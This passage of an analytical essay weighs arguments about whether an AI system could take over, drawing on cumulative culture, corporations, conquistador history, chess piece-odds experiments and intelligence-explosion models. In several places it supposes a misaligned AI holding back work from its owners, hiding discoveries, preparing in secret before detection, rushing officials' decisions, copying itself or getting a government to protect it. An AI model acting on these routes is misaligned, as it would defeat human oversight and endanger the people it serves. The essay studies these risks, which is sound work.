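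So Patel's argument is strongest against the assumption that a system built to excel at science and programming will also excel at gaining power. It is weaker if the system also has political skill. Even then, the system would have to win people's trust, and officials might refuse to give authority to any AI system, however able, which is an obstacle a clever human candidate doesn't face.

Patel also distinguishes the power of individuals from that of societies. Richard Trevithick, who built the first successful high-pressure steam engines, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like him, and their inventions helped it build an empire. The economist Garett Jones similarly argues that a country's average test scores predict its prosperity much better than a person's score predicts that person's income. Patel therefore expects automated firms to gain power through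 ordinary competition, with no single AI outwitting everyone else.

### Cumulative culture

Many introductions to AI risk begin with the claim that humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent. Grace points out that power among animals doesn't neatly follow intelligence. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats, but they don't rule gnats or obviously have more control over their surroundings.

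She thinks humans became powerful mainly by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice might spend a whole day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of millions of people, most of them dead, and from the banks, roads and communications that let him trade with the living. Geniuses of Bob's time live much as he does. Barak and Edelman similarly think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on.

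The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops this account in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He points to experiments in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space and quantity, but were far better at copying a solution that someone had shown them. He also describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in central Australia and ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people used as a staple. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably left out the preparation steps that make it safe. They wasted away despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

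Individual ability still matters in Henrich's account, because a species needs some minimum ability before culture can accumulate. Chimpanzees, for example, could not learn engineering from books. Above that minimum, differences in individual ability explain little of the change from the Stone Age to the present.

### Does this account make AI more or less dangerous?

Cumulative culture is a reason to doubt that a single AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would gain great power. Grace argues that people often imagine such a system quickly inventing technology somewhat better than humanity's, and that this confuses what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose cleverness was legendary. By this reasoning, a mind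 twice as good as the best scientist would greatly help a large project but would be a poor substitute for one.

Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the best individual instead of the total effort. Suppose several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty level 9, but nobody can solve level 10. A system that solves level 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it can do something that all of humanity can't. The recent proofs in mathematics are closer to this example than to the Manhattan Project. A takeover probably involves both kinds of problem. Finding a decisive flaw in a computer system might take one brilliant idea, while building an army takes a lot of labour.

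The same account is much less reassuring when applied to a large population of AI systems. They can read most of what people have written, and a new copy of a model begins with everything the original learned in training. A human expert needs decades to build up their knowledge and can pass on only part of it. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at extracting information from the human record and at coordinating with one another. If these abilities made humans dominant over other animals, AI systems could have a bigger advantage over people than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests.

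People who would oppose AI systems can also read the human record, so reading it can only bring an AI system level with humanity's knowledge. To get ahead, AI systems would have to make discoveries and keep them secret. Grace thinks most would have no reason to do this, because people normally get more by selling their work and buying what others make than by trying to invent everything themselves. AI systems' discoveries would then become part of humanity's shared knowledge, and the systems' owners would receive the payment.

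That argument holds as long as the systems do the work their owners want. A misaligned system might sell most of its work and hold back a little. The amount depends on how closely its owners inspect its work and how much of its thinking it can devote to its own purpose. Grace adds that the total quantity of AI labour matters. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could.

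### Corporations

A corporation is already a kind of superhuman agent. It can design an airliner or supply food to a continent, which no individual could do, and it pursues profit even when that conflicts with what most people want. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument for AI catastrophe, and the argument still seems to lead to disaster. Since most people don't expect corporations to end human control of the future, she concludes that the original argument must be missing a step.

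The usual reply is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or leave, and they need food and clean air like everyone else. A company also becomes harder to coordinate as it grows, and it can't copy its best engineer. These differences are real, but they partly support Grace's point. If these restraints keep corporations safe, superhuman ability isn't enough for a takeover, and the argument for AI catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack them.

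The history of corporations is also less comforting than Grace's version suggests. The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600, and by the early 1800s it ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian. It borrowed from Indian bankers, exploited rivalries between Indian rulers and could call on the British navy. The British government took over the Company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's own troops. So a corporation can conquer a large country, but this one had the help of a state that could later dissolve it.

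### Three conquests

The Company's early success resembles the conquests described in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo argues from these conquests that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, and that an AI system could therefore start small. He wrote the piece for AI Impacts. He is not a historian, and he based his accounts on encyclopedia articles.

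| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico | Francisco Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 at the final siege | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Rulers and factions with local rivals |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Before the invasion | Played no part in his success |
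| Time taken | 1519–1521 | Capital taken in 1533, last resistance ended in 1572 | Main ports taken between 1507 and 1515 |

Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannons to face an empire of several million people. He gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. The Spanish governor of Cuba then sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him for exceeding his orders, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses. He found refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned with them the next year. The final siege lasted three months, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*.

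Pizarro reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa just after Atahualpa had won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro promised friendship, ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him prisoner. For months he gave orders to the empire through his captive, then killed him. The Spaniards next ruled through Manco Inca, who escaped and led a revolt. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco.

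Albuquerque instead wanted to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, so that Portugal could shut out its competitors. His opponents were richer and had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. The Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and guns.

Kokotajlo thinks technology can't be the whole explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they knew the country much better than he did. He thinks they would have lacked the necessary skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro could also copy Cortés, while the Inca had no news of what had happened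 in Mexico.

He concludes that to take power, an AI might not need exotic weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything, only an advantage over its opponents like the one Cortés had over his. He thinks it might succeed even if it began with little knowledge of the world, as Cortés did. It might also work through people who followed its advice, who could defeat those who didn't and then find that the AI had become the real ruler.

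### Allies, epidemics and divisions

The Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. To the Tlaxcalans, the war could have looked like the defeat of an old enemy with the help of some well-armed foreigners. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the Spaniards would have failed without disease and native disunity.

Kokotajlo can answer that winning allies was the skill he had in mind. But that doesn't show the Spaniards were better at diplomacy than the Tlaxcalans, who also chose their allies well and were on the winning side. The balance of power later moved steadily towards the Spaniards because more of them kept arriving while disease kept killing the native population.

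Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed many of Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Nobody counted the dead, but estimates often put them at a quarter of the population or more. They included Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had succeeded Cortés's hostage. In Peru, an epidemic in the 1520s, probably of a European disease, killed an unknown number of people, including the emperor and his chosen heir. The struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Most Spaniards had acquired immunity as children, which gave them an enormous advantage unrelated to intelligence.

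After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew this qualification after reading three long history books. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war.

Albuquerque's success was also smaller than Kokotajlo claims. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but in that year he attacked Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Merchants continued to ship spices through the Red Sea, and the great land empires survived. A small force with good ships could hold harbours, which is much easier than governing a continent.

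### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He argues that the conquistadors had few failures and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But many other expeditions failed, including some with the same advantages as Cortés and Pizarro.

In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed to Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya warriors killed roughly half of them. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later. In China, Ming fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

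Hernando de Soto is the most informative case. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and had become rich from the conquest. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. He tried the method that had worked on Atahualpa, seizing chiefs and making their people obey him. He died on the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually escaped to Mexico without conquering anything.

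De Soto had more soldiers than Pizarro and similar weapons, and he had taken part in the ambush in which Pizarro captured the Inca emperor. But he met many separate chiefdoms, and capturing one chief gave him no power over the next. Yucatán had no single ruler either, and the last independent Maya kingdom there held out until 1697. If Kokotajlo's explanation were right, and the conquistadors won through superior cunning gained from experience, de Soto should have done well. His failure suggests that Pizarro owed much of his success to an empire that obeyed its emperor even when he was a prisoner.

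The successes still matter despite the failures, because Europeans could lose one expedition and send another. Pizarro had turned back from earlier voyages before he reached the Inca emperor. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, three independent attempts would have a 49% chance of at least one success. A population of AI systems might also be able to try repeatedly. But modern defenders would probably hear about the first attempt within hours, whereas the Inca never learned what had happened to the Aztecs.

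### Why these cases don't isolate intelligence

The conquests show that a small group with better equipment or information can defeat a vastly larger society. Premise 4 of the takeover argument, that a gap in ability can outweigh a head start in numbers and resources, is therefore not absurd, and the gap might not have to be enormous. But the winning groups usually had local allies and a divided opponent, and their home countries could send more men.

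Nobody has good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Inca. The Spaniards had steel, horses, ships, writing, immunity to the diseases they brought and experience of earlier conquests, most of which they had inherited from other people. Historians can't use these wars to measure what intelligence contributed, because none of them was between two groups that had the same advantages and differed only in intelligence.

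An AI system might acquire some of the same advantages without being more intelligent than people. It can't catch smallpox or any other human disease, so a pandemic would weaken its opponents directly but harm the system only through the loss of people who maintain its power supply and computers. If it had access to enough hardware, it could reinforce itself by making copies, much as Spain sent more ships. But Cortés arrived with his own weapons and soldiers, which an AI system might not have, and people might be able to switch the system off.

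## How large a shortage of resources can skill overcome?

Chess is one of very few contests in which people can measure how much skill makes up for how much material. A much stronger player can give *piece odds*, which means starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The players' ratings measure the difference in skill, and the difference in resources is the missing piece. The players can also repeat the game as often as they like, whereas nobody can refight the siege of Tenochtitlan with fewer cannons to find out how much the cannons mattered.

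### The Elo formula

Chess ratings use a scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating *Ra* and player B has the rating *Rb*, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent gets, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

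In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal put his own rating at about 1,100, typical of a casual player, and that of the program Stockfish 14 at 3,549. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,449 points gives him an expected score of about one in 1.3 million, which is too small to check by playing. He thought his real chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

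### titotal's experiment

He then took pieces away from Stockfish. Without its queen, the program lost nine games out of ten, and it won the tenth only because he blundered his own queen. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and he first won about 30 games later, a win rate of roughly 2%. Without a knight, it won every game.

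These samples are small. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. But other players also find Stockfish easy to beat when it has no queen, including M ANSARI in the computer chess forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

titotal's method was to avoid bad blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, he started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops had gone, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces with which to set traps.

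titotal used the result against an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Miles compared people to an amateur facing a far stronger chess player. He replied that he could beat a vastly superior opponent if he had an extra queen. By Miles's reasoning, Stockfish should have found some brilliant way to win without its queen, but it didn't. If people discovered a hostile AI system early, they might have a huge lead in resources. They might also defeat it with the help of a less capable AI system that they could control.

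*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. It rates the program AlphaZero at 3,500 and values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so losing the queen should reduce AlphaZero's rating to about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score 99.7% against it.

titotal's point about logic still holds, since a superior opponent can lose if its handicap is large enough. But both estimates of how large the handicap must be turned out to be badly wrong.

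### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. This works in an even game, but when Stockfish plays without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies. This assumption then gives it little basis for choosing moves that are difficult to answer, whereas a human in the same position would try to set traps.

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that uses AlphaZero's methods and is about as strong as Stockfish in ordinary chess. Volunteers have built versions of it, known as bots, to play with missing pieces. They began with contempt, a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play became much worse as more pieces were removed. When the bishops were missing, the ordinary neural networks played as if they still had them.

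The volunteers then trained networks specifically to play without a piece. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these bots on his home computers, and the discussion under his *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes the training. A Leela network starts each game without a piece and plays hundreds of thousands of games against a network that imitates human players. A new network learns from these games how to play well without the piece and how people tend to play the other side.

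The third change was to the search, the process by which the program explores possible continuations. Suppose a trap wins a rook if the opponent misses the only good reply. An ordinary search eventually finds that reply, assumes that the opponent will find it too, and abandons the trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the opponent's likely replies after a small number of visits to a position. The program keeps thinking harder about its own moves but continues to expect the opponent's early mistakes. These are the win rates at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

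| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With more search, the ordinary program eventually became worse at beating a weaker opponent, because its calculations assumed increasingly strong replies. In online games against people, the new search added about 150 rating points.

The bots also avoid exchanges. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that this would be right against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. So part of the improvement comes from playing the handicap correctly, not from knowledge of human weaknesses.

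M ANSARI finds Stockfish easy to beat when it plays without its queen, but has won only about 20% of some 1,400 games, many of them very fast, against Leela's queen-odds bot. The two programs are about equally strong in ordinary chess, so a rating from even games is a poor guide to how a program will do in uneven ones. An AI system attempting a takeover would likewise need to know what mistakes its opponents make. Leela's developers had large collections of human games and good imitations of human players to practise against, but an AI system would have no equally well-tested imitation of a government.

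### Matches against strong players

The table lists some of the main results. An increment is the time a player gains with each move.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes, 30-second increment | Joel Benjamin | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, 2-second increment | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, 2-second increment | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
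| Queen | Bullet, usually about 1 minute | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew |
| Rook | 90 minutes, 30-second increment | 17 players in Jerusalem | Won 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, 1-second increment | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best players of blitz, chess with only a few minutes per player. In May 2025 he played LeelaKnightOdds at knight odds, and he won the first game, then drew two and lost 13, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). He had planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. His score of 12.5% was still better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without winning any. At rook odds, a few weeks later, he won two games, drew five and lost seven. He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

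Benjamin, a former United States champion, did better with more time. VnExpress reports in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* that he won his first two games in January 2025 by blocking the position with pawns, and that chess programs have long played blocked positions badly. This weakness is a milder version of the blind spot that amateurs exploited in Go programs. The match took place about a month before the bots began to use search-contempt.

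The best test so far with long thinking times took place on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games at rook odds against players rated from 1,900 to 2,463. The organisers offered prize money so that people would play seriously. Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

A *performance rating* is the rating at which a player would have expected the score he actually got. Leela scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

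*D* = 400 log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)) = 400 log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so its performance rating was 2,166 + 155 = 2,321, the level of a strong master. With only 31 games, the margin of error is more than 100 points in each direction. The estimate may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

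The winners had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, when each player had three minutes and no time added per move. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. After more than 400 further games, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, although he had lost more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25–32, and nobody else came close. A second challenge, in which Leela starts without both knights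 against opponents with all their pieces, opened on March 21.

### What thinking time is worth

At rook odds in blitz, Leela's performance rating against top-50 grandmasters was 2,909, almost 600 points above its 2,321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so its human opponents used almost all of the extra time.

Most of that difference would exist without any handicap, since people play roughly 500 points better in long games than in blitz. The opponents also differed, and against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2,417, which reduces the gap to about 490. Leela Chess Zero explains that the bot accepts early draws when doing badly, and that stronger players are more likely to refuse a draw and then lose.

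Small amounts of time can matter too. Beating Leela in the 2026 challenge took more than 70 moves on average, so adding a one-second increment gave the winner over a minute extra in a three-minute game. The bot's performance fell by more than 100 points after this change, although its opponents also had more practice by then. Kaufman estimated that Nakamura would need ten minutes with a five-second increment to play on even terms at knight odds. That is about three times as long as he had. The extra time would have to make up the roughly 340 points implied by his score of 12.5%.

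In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objects that blitz proves very little because anyone can overlook an obvious move when hurrying. Kaufman replied in the same discussion that a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as someone rated 2,200 with half an hour. If he is right, blitz results show what Leela can do against good players with more time, though not against the best. Whittington's objection still matters for a takeover, because people might have more time to respond. An AI system that could force officials to decide within minutes would have an advantage like Leela's in fast games, but a plan that unfolded in public over several months would give them time to look for hidden dangers.

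### Where the limit lies

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games, an opponent rated about 2,600 would score 50% against Leela if it started without a knight. The opponent's rating would be about 2,400 if Leela started without a rook, and 2,000 if it started without both knights. Leela is rated around 3,600 in ordinary chess, so a knight makes up for roughly 1,000 points of skill, a rook for 1,200 and two knights for 1,600. These figures are approximate because programs get their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

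The same estimates help explain why titotal found an extra rook less useful than two extra bishops. At the start of a game, a rook stuck in the corner is worth about 4 points, on a scale where losing a particular pawn counts as 1. A bishop is worth about 3.5 and a queen about 8. His three handicaps, a rook, two bishops and a queen, were therefore worth about 4, 7 and 8 points, which matches the order of his results.

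An extra chess piece is worth less to a weaker player, so a lead in resources protects people only if they know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman, whose rating was about 2,400, as saying that he could give a knight to someone rated 1,800 and expect an even match, which made the knight worth about 600 points at that level. A player rated 1,400 could give a knight to one rated 1,100, so there it was worth 300. For an average eight-year-old, it might be worth 50, because children lose pieces by accident so often that one more makes little difference.

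titotal would probably lose badly to the queen-odds bot in blitz. Leela Chess Zero puts the strength needed to break even close to that of an international master, typically about 2,400. By the Elo formula, someone rated 1,100 would score about one point in 1,800 games, whereas titotal scored nine out of ten against Stockfish. He would do better with more time, and the formula is unreliable at such extremes, but the change is still enormous. It didn't require a program that was much stronger at ordinary chess.

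But even beginners can beat Leela if it is missing enough pieces. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating it when it started without bishops or knights. It took about 40 minutes and several failed attempts. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

The post also cautions that its win rates may overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing play on, and many copy the bot's fast pace. But the bots could still improve moderately, according to the post, for example by studying a particular opponent's past games. So today's results don't show the limit of what skill could achieve at chess.

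A player who made no serious mistakes would win every game with an extra queen, so Leela's success depends on its opponent's errors, however much it improves. Kaufman refuses the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess program because a person with such help could easily beat the bot.

### How far the analogy holds

titotal acknowledges that chess leaves out several things that would help the more intelligent side. People can keep secrets, change sides and invent new weapons, but chess players see the whole board, a bishop can't be bribed, and nobody can design a better knight. Resources can also grow. An AI system that began with very little might earn money or recruit helpers before anyone opposed it, whereas Leela can't get its queen back without taking a pawn all the way across the board.

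A commenter on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that games leave more room for skill as the number of possible strategies grows, from noughts and crosses to chess to Go. The real world has far more possible strategies than any of these games. A reader of titotal's essay points out that designers of strategy video games often give the computer extra resources at high difficulty levels, and good human players still beat it. However, having more strategies to choose from only helps someone who can tell which ones will work.

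Readers also challenged titotal's assumption that people would catch a hostile AI system early. Leela's opponents know from the first move that they are in a contest and exactly what their advantage is. A system that prepared in secret, as in Bostrom's story, might make up most of its disadvantage before people noticed, and the relevant handicap is the one that remains at that point.

Other differences favour people. Leela has played more than a million handicap games, and its developers could adjust it after each defeat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument from AI control research that human testers can learn from a failed attack and try again, but an AI system caught attempting one would probably be in a much worse position. People would have no second chance either if they lost control permanently, whereas Xiong could recover from a bad first day.

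The Elo formula also gives each side half a point for a draw, but people who prevent a takeover keep what they were defending, at least until the next attempt. Leela scored 71% in Jerusalem but won only 58% of its games, so its opponents avoided defeat 42% of the time. Avoiding defeat can also take less skill than winning. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, the amateur Pablo Ignacio Restrepo reports drawing five of his 14 games against the same bot and winning none. In several of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth.

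Finally, governments can change the rules in ways that Nakamura couldn't, by passing laws, seizing equipment or bombing a data centre. titotal notes that an AI system's disadvantage could be far larger than a queen if every army opposed it. These powers are useful only if people agree to use them and know which computers to target, and a system that had spread to many countries would make both harder. The system might also change the rules itself, for example by persuading a government to protect it.

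## Could a large gap open before people and rival systems catch up?

Governments need months at best to pass a law or agree to seize a data centre, so these powers protect people only if the warning comes early enough. Premise 3 of the takeover argument is that the gap will open too quickly for that, before people and institutions adapt. The usual reason for expecting this is the *intelligence explosion*, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Researchers now call this process *recursive self-improvement*.

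### A simple model of the explosion

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, and AI systems do all its research. Let *S* be its software level, meaning how much AI work it gets out of each chip, and let *I* be its cumulative research effort. The model is

*S* = *I*^*r*

where *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the cumulative effort doubles the software level. If *r* is 2, it quadruples it.

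The feedback comes from a second assumption, that the research done each month is proportional to *S*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. To double *S*, the company has to multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the company also does research twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

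With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 135% as long as the last, and progress slows down even though the AI researchers keep improving. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 4.4 months at *r* = 1.5 and about four and a half years at *r* = 0.7.

With *r* = 1.5, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in under five months. Nobody expects that to happen, since software must have some limit, but the model could still describe events well until software nears that limit.

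*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a best guess of 1.2. It estimates about a 60% chance that, once AI can fully replace human AI researchers, better software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Davidson later conceded in the discussion under the paper that nobody knows how far software can improve, and that the uncertainty is much wider than their simulations reflected.

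The historical evidence for *r* is thin. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and, with a wide margin of error, about 1.4 for image recognition. These values fall on opposite sides of 1, so whether the model predicts an explosion can depend on which example is used.

### Thorstad's and Grace's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that believers in an intelligence explosion assume rapid growth without enough evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count his paper among the strongest sceptical ones. One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it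 did in the early 1970s.

The model already allows for this, however, because each doubling takes more research than the last whatever the value of *r*. The outcome depends on whether the required research grows faster than research capacity. Chip density doubled just over 20 times in the period Bloom studied, so an 18-fold increase in research effort works out at roughly 15% more per doubling. A research workforce that doubled in size each time would easily keep up. Returns to research may be lower for software than for chips, as the Stockfish estimate suggests, but the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

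Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that such comparisons depend on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so if a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's example, but it should also make people cautious about the model, since a thousandfold increase in *S* may not be a thousandfold increase in anything that brings power.

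Grace objects that a feedback loop isn't necessarily fast. Technology has always helped people make better technology, but this has taken centuries. She also considers the evolutionary argument that small differences between human and ape brains led to enormous differences in achievement, so a small step beyond human ability could too. She replies that some of the brain differences may have helped mainly with communication, and that AI researchers won't necessarily find an equally powerful improvement just as their systems reach human level.

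### Chips, experiments and waiting

Thorstad's third objection is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step. AI researchers must train models and run experiments, and both use a lot of computing power. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, instantaneous coding would only double their pace. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree.

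Barak and Edelman also note that AI systems have improved largely because companies used more data and computing power. If that remains the main source of progress, a system can't become much more capable just by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire more hardware, which is slower and harder to hide.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined two such bottlenecks: training a new system from scratch takes months, and many ideas need expensive experiments. They concluded that companies might find ways around both. For example, AI systems could make training more efficient, so each generation would take less time to train than the last.

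Ord doubts that this can continue for long. He calls the time it takes to complete one loop the *generation time*, and proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. A system can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

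Ord therefore thinks that progress in an explosion would probably accelerate as machines took over the research, settle at a much faster but constant growth rate once the generation time stopped falling, and finally level off, perhaps well below the best possible intelligence because of limits in the hardware, methods or training data. He adds that even unlimited efficiency might not help a system much at tasks whose results nobody can score automatically, such as most of politics.

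A minimum time between generations of AI systems makes a takeover within minutes of the first human-level system very unlikely, but a takeover within a year is harder to rule out. If each generation took a month and doubled the software level, twelve generations would improve it about 4,000-fold.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

To look for signs that the loop had started, METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, examining internal data and conducting about fifteen staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

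The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

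In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Bottlenecks can make that difference large. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast.

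The estimate of a doubling is uncertain too. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR said this lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline period.

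Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

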